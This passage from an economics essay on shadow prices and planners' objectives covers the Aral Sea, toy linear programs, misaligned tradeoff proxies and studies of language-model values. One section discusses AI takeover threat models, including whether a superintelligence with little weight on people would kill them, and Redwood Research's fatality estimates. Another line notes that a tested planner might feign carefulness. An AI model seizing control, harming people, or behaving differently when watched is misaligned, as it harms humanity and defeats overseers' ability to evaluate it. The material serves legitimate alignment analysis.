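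If the doctrine had been true, the right price for water would have been zero, as it is for any resource that is left over after all uses are met. The mistake was one of fact. Tolmazin says that the hydroelectric planners of the 1930s and 1940s, in their hurry, never worked out reliable water budgets for the rivers they altered. Without those budgets, water could seem plentiful until it ran out.

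### Cheaper cotton or a living sea

A correct price for irrigation water would have discouraged waste. A farm that pays nothing for water has no reason to line its canals or choose a crop that needs less water. Under Kantorovich's method, the farm would have paid whatever the water could earn on the best alternative field.

But the charge would not have sent the saved water to the sea. Suppose the planner with 100 units of land and 180 of water can save 20 units of water by lining canals. Each unit of water is worth 0.5, so lining the canals is worthwhile if it costs less than 10. The planner then has 200 units of water, and its best plan uses all of them to produce 50 units of grain and 50 of computing, worth 250. None of the saved water stays in the river.

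The enterprises that Kantorovich described in 1939 had to overfulfil their plans as well as fulfil them. If a farm had instead faced a fixed quota for cotton and gained nothing from delivering more, it might have left the water it saved in the river.

The sea would have had a value of its own in the plan only if the targets had named it or something that came from it. Suppose the required mix had included a tonne of Aral fish for every ten tonnes of cotton. Kantorovich's method counts output only in complete sets, so it would have set aside enough river water for that catch, and the price of water would have included its contribution to the fish. A general target for fish would have been much weaker. According to Tolmazin, the Soviet Ministry of Fisheries was responsible for catches and for protecting fish stocks, but a ministry can make up a national total with fish from the ocean.

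Even a target for Aral fish would have protected only as much of the sea as the fish needed, just as the buckwheat grower keeps only five units of meadow. People on the shore also valued their harbours, a milder climate and air free of salt and dust from the exposed seabed. Kantorovich said in his Nobel lecture that existing methods often could not solve the problem of protecting nature, and that it needed new ideas.

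A story from a Leningrad factory shows how one plant's target can draw attention to a good that another plant's plan omits. In the late 1940s the Egorov works, which built railway cars, used Kantorovich's methods to cut sheet metal and, as Gardner tells it, halved its scrap. Steel plants in the region had relied on that scrap. The Leningrad party summoned Kantorovich to answer a charge of sabotaging the economy, and he got out of trouble only because the military needed him for its atomic programme. The saving was probably good for the country, since metal is usually worth more in a railway car than as scrap. But the steel plants' loss drew attention quickly, presumably because steel was in the plan too.

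### Was this an optimizing planner?

No one ever solved a linear program for the Soviet economy. Boldyrev and Düppe conclude that "programming the USSR" was never really possible. Gardner noted in 1990 that a detailed national plan would require hundreds of thousands of multipliers, more than the computers of the time could handle. Kantorovich complained late in life that the number of industries using such calculations had halved from one five-year plan to the next.

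Actual Soviet plans came partly out of bargaining. Tolmazin describes managers who evaded central priorities to meet their own targets, and brokers known as "pushers" who obtained scarce materials for them. The managers traded in bonuses, housing, passes to holiday resorts and business trips abroad. Kantorovich acknowledged that local officials were concerned with actual prices and methods of assessment, whatever the theoretical valuations were. He added that planning could succeed only if people had a personal interest in supplying correct information.

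This is a serious objection to treating the Aral Sea as a test of the theorems. A plan that is not optimal may have no consistent set of shadow prices, so there may be no true Soviet shadow price for a cubic metre of water from the Amu Darya. It is also unclear whether the irrigation served the planners' own goals well. Tolmazin reports that it failed to bring sustained growth in crop yields because of water shortages and pollution in the south. Private plots, which occupied 3 per cent of the arable land and had no massive irrigation works, produced about 30 per cent of the country's milk and up to 63 per cent of its potatoes.

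However, the exchange argument requires only that officials get credit for cotton and none for the Aral Sea, and that they can use the sea's water to grow cotton. Their plan need not be fully optimal. Soviet officials met these conditions whether or not they were good at growing cotton. The case is therefore reasonable evidence that planners use up what their targets omit, but weak evidence of how close a real planner comes to the best plan, or of what the sea's water was worth to that planner.

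Another objection is that the planners made this choice knowingly. Micklin reports that many specialists expected irrigation to shrink the sea and thought the exchange worthwhile. They had calculated that a cubic metre of river water would bring in far more on the fields than in the sea. If that is right, the planners did put a value on the sea, but a low one, like someone who clears a wetland after deciding that it is worth 1 a unit.

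This is partly convincing. Officials also knew that dams harmed fish, since, according to Tolmazin, they made the fishing industry pay for fish passages, which never worked. But the calculation compared farm output with only the tangible economic benefits of the sea, such as its catch. It left out the dust, the effects on climate and what people would have paid to keep the place they lived in. A single figure for each cubic metre of water also does not show the point at which further withdrawals destroy the fishery, so the planners could have been right to start diverting the rivers but wrong to continue.

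The Aral Sea cannot show that planning is worse for nature than markets, because market economies have also used up water that nobody priced properly. Tolmazin mentions the Ogallala Aquifer, a huge body of groundwater stretching from Texas to Nebraska, which was already being depleted when he wrote. A farmer there who pumps less leaves more water for the neighbours, but no one pays the farmer for it.

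Tolmazin attributes the difference between the American and Soviet systems to who can object. In the United States, he argues, a project that would reshape a landscape has to survive an open debate in which people with a stake in it can take part. In the Soviet Union, a small circle of obedient scientists advised the leadership, and local people who resented a scheme could only resist it passively. His comparison makes American practice look better than it was, since he also cites records from 1974 to 1981 that show chemical pollution increasing widely in American rivers. Lead was an exception. Although no one had ever put a price on a lead-free river, lead pollution declined after the government restricted leaded petrol.

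## Is it enough to give every good some weight?

Adding an omitted good to the objective may not be enough to protect it. That depends on how large the good's weight is, how much the planner could gain by using its resources elsewhere, and whether the good becomes more valuable as it becomes scarce. If Soviet officials had received a little credit for every cubic kilometre of water in the Aral Sea, they would still have sent the water to the fields as long as they got more credit for the cotton.

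### The threshold

Until now the wetland has covered at most 20 units of land. Suppose the planner can also create new wetland, on as much land as it likes, and that each unit adds a constant v to the objective. The problem is then to

maximize 2g + 3c + vw, subject to g + c + w ≤ 100, g + 3c + w ≤ 180, and g, c, w ≥ 0.

| Weight of wetland, v | Grain | Computing | Wetland | Price of land | Price of water |
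|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Between 2 and 3 | 0 | 40 | 60 | (3v − 3)/2 | (3 − v)/2 |
| Above 3 | 0 | 0 | 100 | v | 0 |

With a weight of 1.9 on wetland, the planner protects no more of it than with a weight of zero. As with the orchards, the planner produces none of a good whose weight is below its opportunity cost, which for wetland is 2. Just above 2, the planner switches completely from grain to wetland, because the two need the same inputs and whichever is worth more gets all 60 units of each input. At a weight of 2.5, for example, the inputs for a unit of grain are worth 2.5 and the grain only 2. The planner keeps using land for computing until the weight reaches 3, when a unit of land alone is worth as much as the computing on it. Above 3, the planner turns all its land into wetland and leaves 80 units of water unused.

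At a weight of exactly 2, the planner is indifferent between grain and wetland, and any amount of wetland from 0 to 60 is equally good. So if people want 20 units of wetland alongside 40 of grain, no constant weight will reliably produce that plan. (If only 20 units could ever exist, any weight above 2 would save them all.)

The threshold can also change. At a weight of 2.2, the planner keeps 60 units of wetland. If computing then adds 7 instead of 3, the land and water in a unit of wetland are worth 7/3, or about 2.33. This is more than the unchanged weight of 2.2, so the planner drains all 60 units. Someone who sets a weight using today's prices is therefore assuming that future prices will stay below it.

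The lake has a threshold too. Suppose the planner's objective subtracts a fixed amount for each unit of salt. If the amount is 0.9, computing is worth 2.1, which is still more than grain, so the planner puts the same 40 units of salt into the lake. Once the amount exceeds 1, the planner gives up computing and stops putting salt into the lake.

Any positive weight is enough when the opportunity cost of protecting the good is zero. A planner that gives even a tiny weight to a heath on idle land will not store rubble there if it can store the rubble elsewhere at no extra cost.

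### Value that rises with scarcity

A constant weight is often a poor description of what people want, since the last marsh in a region usually matters more to them than one of a hundred. Suppose instead that w units of wetland add a·ln(w) to the objective, where ln is the natural logarithm and a is a positive number. One more unit then adds about a/w, which falls as the wetland grows. The planner expands the wetland until the next unit is worth just what it costs:

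a/w = 2, so w = a/2.

With a = 10 the planner keeps 5 units, and with a = 40 it keeps 20. The formula applies only up to 60 units, because beyond that there is no grain left to replace. This objective can produce a mixed plan, which no constant weight could guarantee.

Some wetland survives however small a is, because its marginal value rises without limit as the amount of it approaches zero. Economists call this property an Inada condition, after Ken-Ichi Inada. If a plan had no wetland, restoring a small amount e would lose 2e in grain, but for small enough e the gain would exceed that loss, so the plan could not be the best one. This reverses the exchange argument that drives an omitted good to its floor.

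The amount that survives can be tiny. With a = 0.01, the planner keeps 0.005 units. If a unit is a hectare, that is 50 square metres, which is too small for herons to breed in.

Diminishing value alone is not enough. If the wetland adds a·ln(1 + w) instead, the first unit is worth about a, a finite amount, and the threshold returns. With a = 40 the planner keeps 19 units, nearly the same as before, but with a = 2 or less it keeps none. At a = 40 the two formulas give the twentieth unit values of 2.0 and 1.9, so someone who knew only how people value that unit could hardly tell them apart. People's choices when wetland is plentiful are therefore weak evidence of what they would pay for the last of it.

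With a·ln(w), the planner always spends a total of a on wetland. At a price of 2, it keeps a/2 units. If the price rose a hundredfold, it would keep a hundredth as much. It also would not keep more wetland if it became richer. With a = 10 and twice the land and water, it would still keep 5 units, out of 200 units of land instead of 100.

That result depends on constant returns from grain and computing. If the planner's other uses of resources have diminishing value as well, the wetland can keep pace. Suppose the planner divides R units of a single resource between wetland, w, and everything else, x, and maximizes a·ln(w) + b·ln(x). Its best plan is

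w = aR/(a + b).

If a is 1 and b is 999, the wetland gets one thousandth of the resource, whether R is a hundred or a billion.

### Counting everything and still going wrong

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study planners whose objectives include every good. Like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, they model people's utility U as rising with every attribute on a list. A tradeoff proxy is any continuous function V that also rises strictly with every one of those attributes. U and V can differ only in their exchange rates, meaning how much of one attribute is worth giving up for another.

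A planner that maximizes such a proxy always ends up on the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another. From any other state, it could raise some attribute without lowering the others, which would raise its proxy. People's own best state is also on the frontier. But the frontier may be long, and the theorem concerns how far along it a proxy can take the planner.

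Let η be any level of utility below the best that people could attain. A proxy is η-catastrophic if optimizing it ever harder eventually keeps people's expected utility at or below η, wherever the process starts and however it proceeds. When the set of feasible states is bounded, an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists if and only if some point on the frontier gives people utility of η or less. The loss need not be catastrophic in the ordinary sense, because η may be only slightly below the best attainable utility.

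The proof constructs a proxy for any chosen frontier point s⋆. Because s⋆ is on the frontier, no other feasible state is at least as good in every attribute. Cross and colleagues can therefore draw a surface that bends around all the states better than s⋆ and touches the feasible set only at s⋆. They make this surface a level surface of V, a set of states that V ranks equally. Every other feasible state then ranks lower, so s⋆ is the planner's single best choice. The proof does not require the feasible set to be convex.

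In their example, an AI system manages a restaurant's budget. Its objective gives weight to both the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction, and it has accurate data on each. More expensive ingredients make customers happier but leave money for fewer meals. To put numbers on this, suppose the restaurant can serve m meals with satisfaction s as long as s ≤ 100 − m²/100, and that people value the result at m + 2s.

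| What the planner maximizes | Meals | Satisfaction | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| m + 2s | 25 | 93.75 | 212.5 |
| m + s | 50 | 75 | 200 |
| 2m + s | 100 | 0 | 100 |

A planner that gives satisfaction half the weight it deserves does fairly well. If it also counts each meal twice, as in the last row, it provides no satisfaction, even though it always gives satisfaction some weight. Starting from 100 meals, it would have to give up half a meal for the first unit of satisfaction. It values that half meal at 1, exactly what the satisfaction adds. For every later unit, it would have to give up more value in meals than the satisfaction adds.

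An Inada condition on satisfaction would prevent that, because it would make the first bit of satisfaction worth any number of meals. The definition of a tradeoff proxy requires only that V rise with satisfaction, not that it rise steeply near zero. A designer who wants to exclude the last row therefore has to get both the list of attributes and the curvature right. Even then, the planner could leave satisfaction just above zero, like the one that keeps 50 square metres of marsh.

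The weights in the table work like prices. If the feasible set is convex, every point on the frontier has supporting prices, which are non-negative weights, not all zero, that give no feasible plan a higher weighted total than that point. In the restaurant, the supporting prices for a plan with m meals weight a meal m/50 times as much as a unit of satisfaction. For example, a planner maximizing the weighted total will choose 75 meals and satisfaction of 43.75 only if a meal counts 1.5 times as much as a unit of satisfaction.

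Supporting prices make a plan one of the best, but not always the only best one. Equal weights on grain and computing support the plan of 80 units of grain and 20 of computing, which was inconsistent with weights of 2 and 3. But they also support every other mixture from all grain to 60 units of grain and 40 of computing, so the planner has no reason to choose between them. Economies of scale can also make part of the frontier curve inward, and no constant weights can sustain a plan on that part. Cross and colleagues' curved proxies can still reach such a plan.

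This helps a designer who knows what people want, because in a convex problem some set of weights sustains people's best plan. For a designer who doesn't, the theorem implies that listing every attribute rules out almost no plan on the frontier. It does not establish how likely a bad proxy is, as Cross and colleagues acknowledge. They consider assuming that training favours simple proxies, but point out that the probability of a bad one can then be as high or low as one likes, depending on the formal language used to measure simplicity.

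Small weights still prevent waste. A planner that gives the lake any weight will not salt it for no gain. Small weights also usually keep the planner from reaching the worst state. Cross and colleagues prove that a tradeoff proxy can lead there only if the feasible set has a peculiar shape, with a state from which every possible move raises some attributes and lowers others. They consider such shapes possible but not very natural.

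### Would an AI that cared slightly about people spare them?

Researchers who worry about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, disagree about the same threshold on a much larger scale. They disagree about what would happen to people if such a system took control of the world and its objective gave them little or no weight.

Some optimists argue that a superintelligence would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, replies that the sacrifice being small is not enough reason for an AI to make it. An AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors would lose about 4.5 parts in ten billion of its energy by leaving a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, whose fortune he puts at $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but that gives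 him no reason to pay.

People also could not count on buying the sunlight with their work. Yudkowsky notes that the economic principle of comparative advantage, by which even a less productive country gains from trade, assumes that both parties go on existing. It does not guarantee that a worker produces more than the land and food that support the worker could produce in some other use. When cars arrived, horses' work was no longer worth the land and food it required. People would be like the meadow in the earlier example, which the planner keeps only as long as the crop needs its insects.

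This exchange argument assumes a weight of exactly zero, so the opportunity cost is sufficient because it is positive, even though it is tiny. Yudkowsky states the assumption explicitly when he says that the gap is worth leaving only to an AI that has some fondness for something on Earth. He adds that such an AI would not need a large solar system to act on that fondness. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would keep everyone alive.

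Nate Soares, who has long worked with Yudkowsky, makes a similar case in *But why would the AI kill us?* about an AI that is indifferent to people. Such an AI could take the energy in living things as well as the energy in the Sun. Soares adds that people who have built one superintelligence might build a rival, so leaving them alone would make the AI somewhat less secure as well as leave it with fewer resources.

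The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that this leaves out the most important question. He guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing everyone, mainly because it could expand a little sooner. Even a very slight preference about people, for or against, would outweigh so small a gain. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he observed that people willingly spend far more than that on the environment, respect for gods they doubt exist, and many other minor concerns. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50 per cent rather than 99.

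These claims are compatible. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a weight of zero protects nothing, however low the opportunity cost. Christiano says that a low opportunity cost reduces the weight needed to protect a good, and that the weight is probably not zero. But his conclusion also depends on curvature, because a small weight does not necessarily mean a small share of resources.

A reader's comment under Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* supposes an AI that loses 1 for each person it kills and gains 1,000 from each star it uses for its own purposes. This AI would value eight billion lives as much as 8 million stars. The reader expects it to spare people, since 8 million stars is far more than the solar system and far less than everything it could reach. But if it could reach a billion galaxies of 100 billion stars each, a billionth of its resources would be 100 billion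 stars, and a trillionth would be 100 million. If sparing people meant giving up either fraction, the two figures Christiano uses, this AI would let them die. Because its returns are constant, the weight it must put on each life to spare people at a given fraction of its resources rises with the total it could own.

Now suppose the AI's other aims have diminishing returns, and are worth M·ln(x) when it devotes x units of resources to them. Giving up a billionth of its resources lowers that value by about M/1,000,000,000, however many galaxies it has. People survive if the AI values their survival at more than that, which is a very low threshold. Christiano's evidence from human spending fits this case, because people tire of having more of most things, but an AI might not. Yudkowsky argues that an AI with many different wants would probably have at least one that could always use a little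 more energy. If so, the shadow price of energy never falls to zero, but the returns could still diminish, in which case a slight concern for people could be enough.

Soares's main doubt is about what would receive the weight. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something rather like people, but that it might then build an improved imitation instead of keeping the originals. The wetland example shows how this could happen. Suppose the planner values heron habitat, h, at 10·ln(h). A unit of wetland provides one unit of habitat, but an artificial pond provides the same amount with half the land and water. The planner therefore builds 10 units of ponds and drains the whole wetland. The Inada condition ensures that some habitat survives, but it doesn't protect the marsh people loved.

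The opportunity cost is uncertain too. Redwood Research also expects that keeping people alive would mainly delay the AI, probably by less than a month, and estimates the loss at well below a billionth of the AI's eventual resources. Preserving the Earth would take more resources than keeping people in a shelter while industry ruined the planet, so an AI that cared only slightly about people might shelter them without preserving the Earth. The opportunity cost would also be much higher for an AI that was impatient, or that was racing others and could not reach an agreement with them. Christiano considers conflict between AI systems the most likely reason for people to die after a takeover. AI systems as a group would lose almost nothing from a few days' delay, but one of them could lose most of its share.

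The weight might not be positive at all. Soares believes that making an AI care even slightly about people, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it fully, but the online essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that training on human writing might plausibly instil that much concern. Redwood Research estimates that there is perhaps an 85 per cent chance that an AI would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive, and a 20 per cent chance that a small motivation would not be enough. After adding deaths from the takeover itself and other causes, it estimates that a takeover would kill about half of all people on average, with a 25 per cent chance of extinction. These figures are guesses, from what Redwood describes as low-effort notes on a very speculative subject. Nobody has measured the weight, the curvature or the cost for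 any system that could take over.

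## What can an outsider learn from a planner's shadow prices?

An outsider can often measure what an existing planner would give up for its objective. A firm or ministry that plans with linear programming software has a shadow price for each of its limits. An auditor can compare these prices with what people would pay for the same things and look for large gaps.

### Comparing the planner's prices with people's

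The planner with 100 units of land and 180 of water has a shadow price of 0.5 for water, while the households downstream value a unit left in the river at 4. If the planner took one unit less, it would lose 0.5 and the households would gain 4. The gap shows that the planner is taking too much water, but not how much it should return. The planner loses 0.5 for each of the first 80 units it gives up and 2 for each unit after that. If the households' value for another unit has fallen to 1 when the planner is down to 100 units, it should return exactly 80.

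An auditor can check rules the same way. A law that makes the planner keep 5 units of wetland has a shadow price of 2. The law is too weak if people value another standing unit at 3, and too strict if they value it at 1. The shadow price also measures how much the planner would gain by secretly clearing a protected unit.

Ratios of prices are easier to compare than the prices themselves, because the planner's prices are in units of its objective and people's are usually in money. This planner will give up 3 units of water for a unit of land. If local people would trade the two one for one, the planner values at least one of them differently than they do, but we can't tell which from the ratio alone.

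The auditor also needs to know which objective and which limits the prices come from. Warr quotes another economist, Rudra, who remarked sarcastically that people use the phrase "shadow price" all over economic policy discussions without mentioning either.

The lake shows the main weakness of this kind of audit. No constraint limits salt, so there is no multiplier to inspect. The auditor therefore has to start from a list of things people value and check whether each one appears in the constraints. For a missing good, the auditor can add a trial limit and solve the problem again. Limiting salt to 39 units makes the planner replace one unit of computing with one of grain, which lowers its objective by 1. That is what the planner loses by protecting the lake a little, but only the people who use the lake can say how much that protection is worth.

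### Working back from the plan to the objective

An outsider can often see a planner's actions but not its software. With inverse optimization, the outsider can use an observed plan and a known technology to work out which objectives would make that plan optimal. Its counterpart in machine learning, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward function from a sequence of actions.

Suppose an observer sees 60 units of grain and 40 of computing but does not know their weights, a and b. Since the planner produces both goods, the prices of land and water must satisfy p + q = a and p + 3q = b. Solving these equations gives

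p = (3a − b)/2 and q = (b − a)/2.

Neither price can be negative, so b must lie between a and 3a. Every pair of weights in that range makes 60 and 40 a best plan. The observer learns only that the planner values a unit of computing between one and three times as much as a unit of grain. Even weights of zero fit, because they make every plan equally good. Economists call this an identification problem, because many objectives lead to the same behaviour and the observer cannot tell from it which one the planner has.

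An observer can narrow the range far more with two small trade offers than by studying the whole plan. The planner will give at most p/q units of water for a unit of land. If it accepts an offer at 2.9 units and refuses one at 3.1, then b must be between 1.49 and 1.51 times a.

The clearing of the wetland is equally ambiguous. An observer who knows that grain has a weight of 2 can infer only that the wetland's weight is at most 2. The planner would drain the same 20 units whether it valued the wetland almost as much as grain (a weight of 1.9), was indifferent to it (zero) or preferred it gone (−5).

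The observer could offer a payment for each unit left undrained and raise it until the planner stops draining. Any payment above 0.5 is enough if the wetland has a weight of 1.5, but the payment must exceed 2 if the weight is zero.

An outsider can more easily tell a tiny weight from zero when the planner chooses between options that are otherwise equally good for its objective. A planner that gives a heath any positive weight will always store its rubble on a bare yard rather than on the heath if the two sites are otherwise equally good. With a weight of zero it might choose either, so one choice proves little, but a long run of choices in favour of the yard is good evidence that the planner gives the heath some weight. The inference fails if the planner knows about the test and has something to gain by looking careful.

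### What governments pay to save a year of life

Economists have drawn similar inferences about governments. A government that adopts a safety measure costing $100,000 per year of life saved apparently values a year of life at $100,000 or more. If it rejects the measure, it apparently values a year at no more than that. A single planner dividing a fixed budget to save as many years of life as possible would apply the same cut-off to every measure, because otherwise it could save more years by moving money from expensive measures to cheaper ones.

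Tengs and colleagues (1995), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness*, collected published economic analyses of 587 measures in the United States, from vaccinations to asbestos bans. Where they could, they revised the estimates to give the net cost per year of life saved under the same definitions. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion per year of life saved. The median was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries, and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances.

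If these medians are read as prices, Americans valued a year of life almost 150 times as highly when a toxin threatened it as when a disease did. In a second study, Tengs and John Graham estimated that moving money to the cheaper measures would save another 60,200 lives a year at no extra cost.

The law professor Lisa Heinzerling objected that much of this money was never spent. *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (Heinzerling, 2002) points out that nine of the ten most expensive measures were toxin controls that no regulatory agency ever put into effect. Agencies had often rejected such controls because they cost too much. The most expensive, which would have limited chloroform from paper mills at $99 billion per year of life, was never proposed. Like the cleared wetland, the inaction on chloroform gives only an upper limit. It shows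 at most that the government valued a year of life at less than $99 billion.

The second study has the same problem. It covered 185 measures, 90 of them environmental, and the Environmental Protection Agency had implemented only 11 of those 90. Yet Tengs said that the study had assumed zero implementation for only 20 of the 185. Heinzerling concludes that the study treated at least 59 environmental measures as partly in force although no agency had required them, so it could count as savings money that nobody was spending. Tengs replied that, according to experts she had consulted, firms might have adopted some of them anyway. That seems unlikely for measures this expensive, since a firm would bear all the cost and get little of the benefit.

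It is hard to tell how much the objection weakens the estimate. The objection may be significant even though over half of the 60,200 lives came from medicine and only about 5 per cent from toxin control, because those percentages don't show where the money would come from.

Even among rules that the government did issue, the cost per year of life saved varied widely. *Ranking Regulatory Investments in Public Health*, a chapter that the White House's Office of Management and Budget published with the federal budget, compares ten rules using agencies' analyses from 1995 to 2000. Protecting car occupants from head injuries cost $50,000 to $53,000 per year of life saved, while limiting workers' exposure to the solvent methylene chloride cost $1.16 million. The ten rules were not a random sample, and some of the estimates were nearly useless. The estimate for a rule on by-products of disinfecting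 drinking water ranged from less than zero to infinity.

Even with an accurate cost, an outsider can misjudge how much a planner values one good by overlooking another that the same measure buys. One of the ten rules cut nitrogen oxides, partly from power stations, at $373,000 to $714,000 per year of life. That calculation leaves out the benefits to vegetation, ecosystems and coastal waters. Some of the money went towards cleaner estuaries, so counting all of it as spending on human life makes the government seem to value life more highly than it did. OMB acknowledges that leaving out important benefits can make a rule look much less cost-effective than it is, but considers it infeasible to express ecological benefits in the same units as health.

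Officials would not necessarily have agreed if asked directly for their values. Graham and Vaupel (1981) found that the analysts in 35 studies of health, safety and environmental programmes valued lives very differently. Of the 24 studies that put an explicit dollar value on a life, 15 used the earnings that a person loses by dying early, a measure that places almost no value on saving a retired person.

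### Exchange rates inferred from language models

Researchers have also tried to infer what AI systems value. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave language models pairs of outcomes and asked which they preferred, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They then fitted a utility to each outcome, so that a larger difference in utility went with a more consistent choice. For n lives saved in a given country, they fitted the curve

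U(n) = a·ln(n) + b,

with a different a and b for each country. Two such curves give an exchange rate, the number of lives in one country that has the same utility as one life in another. They estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 American lives for 1 Japanese life.

The result depends heavily on forcing the model to choose. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare the same countries on two scales. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale without a neutral answer, but chose "no preference" for every pair on a five-point scale that had one. This is strong evidence against taking the ratio of 10 literally. It doesn't prove that the model would treat everyone equally in practice, because training may have taught it to give the neutral answer whenever one is available. Mazeika and colleagues had already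 noted that GPT-4o may deny such preferences when asked about them directly.

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) questions whether the choices are coherent. It compares seven versions of each of 100 statements, each version more attractive than the last, with 30 fixed alternatives. A coherent model should choose a statement at least as often after each improvement. This standard is strict, since one small dip anywhere counts as a failure. The smallest GPT-5.4 model met it across all seven versions in 25 per cent of comparisons without step-by-step reasoning and 58 per cent with it. The mid-sized model did best, at 74 per cent with reasoning.

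*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 24 models endorsed in the abstract with the values they favored in specific dilemmas. For one large Llama model, the correlation between the two rankings rose from about 0.2 to 0.7 once it could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions. When models could also give those answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to zero or below for many of them, because they made so few definite choices.

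A model might also rank outcomes consistently without giving up anything to bring them about. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models, and these predicted 94 per cent of choices not used in the fitting. They then asked the models to write pieces such as essays and grant abstracts, and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their work won a competition. Other language models judged the work without knowing which outcome was at stake. Work for an outcome the writer ranked high beat work for one it ranked low in 51.2 per cent of decided comparisons, no better than chance.

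The models could have done better work, since the work they produced when directly asked to try hard won 77 per cent of comparisons with work from the ordinary prompt. When the sponsor promised to fund something harmful, their work won only 40 per cent of comparisons against work with no sponsor. So some consequences affected their effort, but the fitted utilities did not predict which of two ordinary consequences would do so.

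Even a sincere and consistent answer would not be a shadow price. If someone offered our planner a free unit of either grain or computing, it would take the computing, which it values at 3, over the grain, which it values at 2. But it has no reason to produce more computing, because the land and water needed for another unit are also worth 3. Similarly, a planner with a weight of 1 on wetland would sincerely say that it prefers a marsh to no marsh, and then drain the marsh because keeping it means giving up 2 elsewhere. Forced choices between outcomes leave out the resources needed to produce them, so at best they reveal direct weights.

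### Where multipliers mislead

Even real multipliers hold only over a limited range and may not be unique. The price of 0.5 for water holds only between 100 and 300 units. At exactly 100, one more unit raises the objective by 0.5 but one fewer lowers it by 2, so software may report any number from 0.5 to 2 as the multiplier.

An auditor needs to know both how much the planner would gain from an extra unit of a good and how much it would lose from having one unit less, because the two can differ. Suppose the planner would gain 0.5 from an extra unit of water and lose 2 from having one unit less, while households value a unit at 1. Moving a unit to the planner would lose the households more than the planner gains, and moving one to the households would lose the planner more than they gain. An auditor who sees only a multiplier of 0.5 will wrongly conclude that the planner should have less water,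 and one who sees only a multiplier of 2 will wrongly conclude that it should have more. *Characterizing Shadow Price via Lagrangian Multiplier for Nonsmooth Problem* (2019) accordingly studies the link between multipliers and shadow prices using directional derivatives, which measure the effect of moving in one direction at a time.

Adding up separate gains is also unreliable at this point. An extra unit of land alone is worth nothing, and an extra unit of water alone is worth 0.5, but together they allow another unit of grain and are worth 2.

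Indivisible choices cause more serious trouble. Suppose computing comes only in whole data centres of 50 units. With 180 units of water, the best plan is one data centre and 30 units of grain, worth 210, with 20 units of land left over. The spare land has a price of zero, and an extra unit of water is worth 2 because it grows another unit of grain. At those prices the data centre uses water worth 300 to produce computing worth 150, so it looks wasteful. But closing it would reduce the total to 200, and no other set of prices would make this plan look like the best one.

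A price of zero can also be misleading here. With 170 units of water, the planner grows 100 units of grain, builds no data centre and leaves 70 units of water unused. One more unit of water would add nothing, so its price is zero, but 30 more would allow a data centre and 50 units of grain, raising the total from 200 to 250. In a convex problem, a price of zero would rule out such a gain. Warr left non-convex production out of his analysis because shadow prices fail there for the same reason that market prices do.

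The way a planning problem is written can change its shadow prices without changing the best plan. Khabarov, Smirnov and Obersteiner (2022), in *Shadow Prices and Optimal Cost in Economic Applications*, imagine a warehouse that stores apples for two periods. Flies damage the apples, and the manager chooses how much pesticide to use in the first period and how many apples to save for the second. Dividing the shadow price of flies by the shadow price of apples seems to give the cost of one more unit of flies. Khabarov and colleagues wrote the problem in four mathematically equivalent ways and got ratios of 0.794, 0.767, 1.027 and 1.000. In the best plan, removing another unit of flies costs 1.000.

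The ratios differ because each multiplier measures the effect of changing one equation. The number of flies depends only on the amount of pesticide, so an equation for the second period's apples can use either quantity. If an extra unit of flies arrived from outside, an equation based on the number of flies would include the resulting damage to those apples, but one based on pesticide would not.

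Khabarov and colleagues conclude that such a ratio is arbitrary and of no use in applications. Their own example supports a narrower conclusion. Let m be the amount of pesticide, which costs m², and let λ and ξ be the multipliers for first-period apples and for flies. In the version that gives 1.000, pesticide affects the result only through its cost and the number of flies. The condition for the best amount of pesticide is then

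2λm + ξ = 0, so −ξ/λ = 2m,

and 2m is exactly the marginal cost of pesticide. In the other three versions, m also appears in at least one equation for the second period, which adds further terms to the condition. An auditor can therefore trust the ratio more after checking that all the effects of the flies pass through the equation whose multiplier is in use. The same caution applies to DICE, a widely used model of climate and the economy, which calculates the social cost of carbon as a ratio of two shadow prices. Whether that estimate is wrong depends on DICE's own equations, and a warehouse of apples can't settle the matter.

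A multiplier can also differ from a resource's value when several planners share a limit. *The Lagrange multiplier is not the shadow value of the limiting resource* (Caputo, 2007) gives an example in which two competing firms emit the same pollutant under a single industry-wide limit. Each firm's multiplier measures what the firm would gain from a looser limit if its rival did not respond. The true value to the firm also includes the effect of the rival's response.

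Suppose a shared limit rises by one unit, and each firm would gain 10 from using the whole extra unit. If its rival takes half, a firm gains only about 5, and less if the rival's extra output lowers the price both can charge. A regulator who added the two firms' multipliers would value the extra unit at 20, because each multiplier measures what one firm would gain from using all of it.

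## Can a limit or a charge supply a missing price?

Someone who notices that a planner leaves out a good, and who can measure what happens to it, can set a limit, such as a minimum area of wetland, or charge the planner for each unit of damage. Every limit has a multiplier, which can be used to set the charge. In the land and water example, a charge equal to the multiplier doesn't have the same effect as the limit, though it might be expected to.

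### Holding a quantity in the middle

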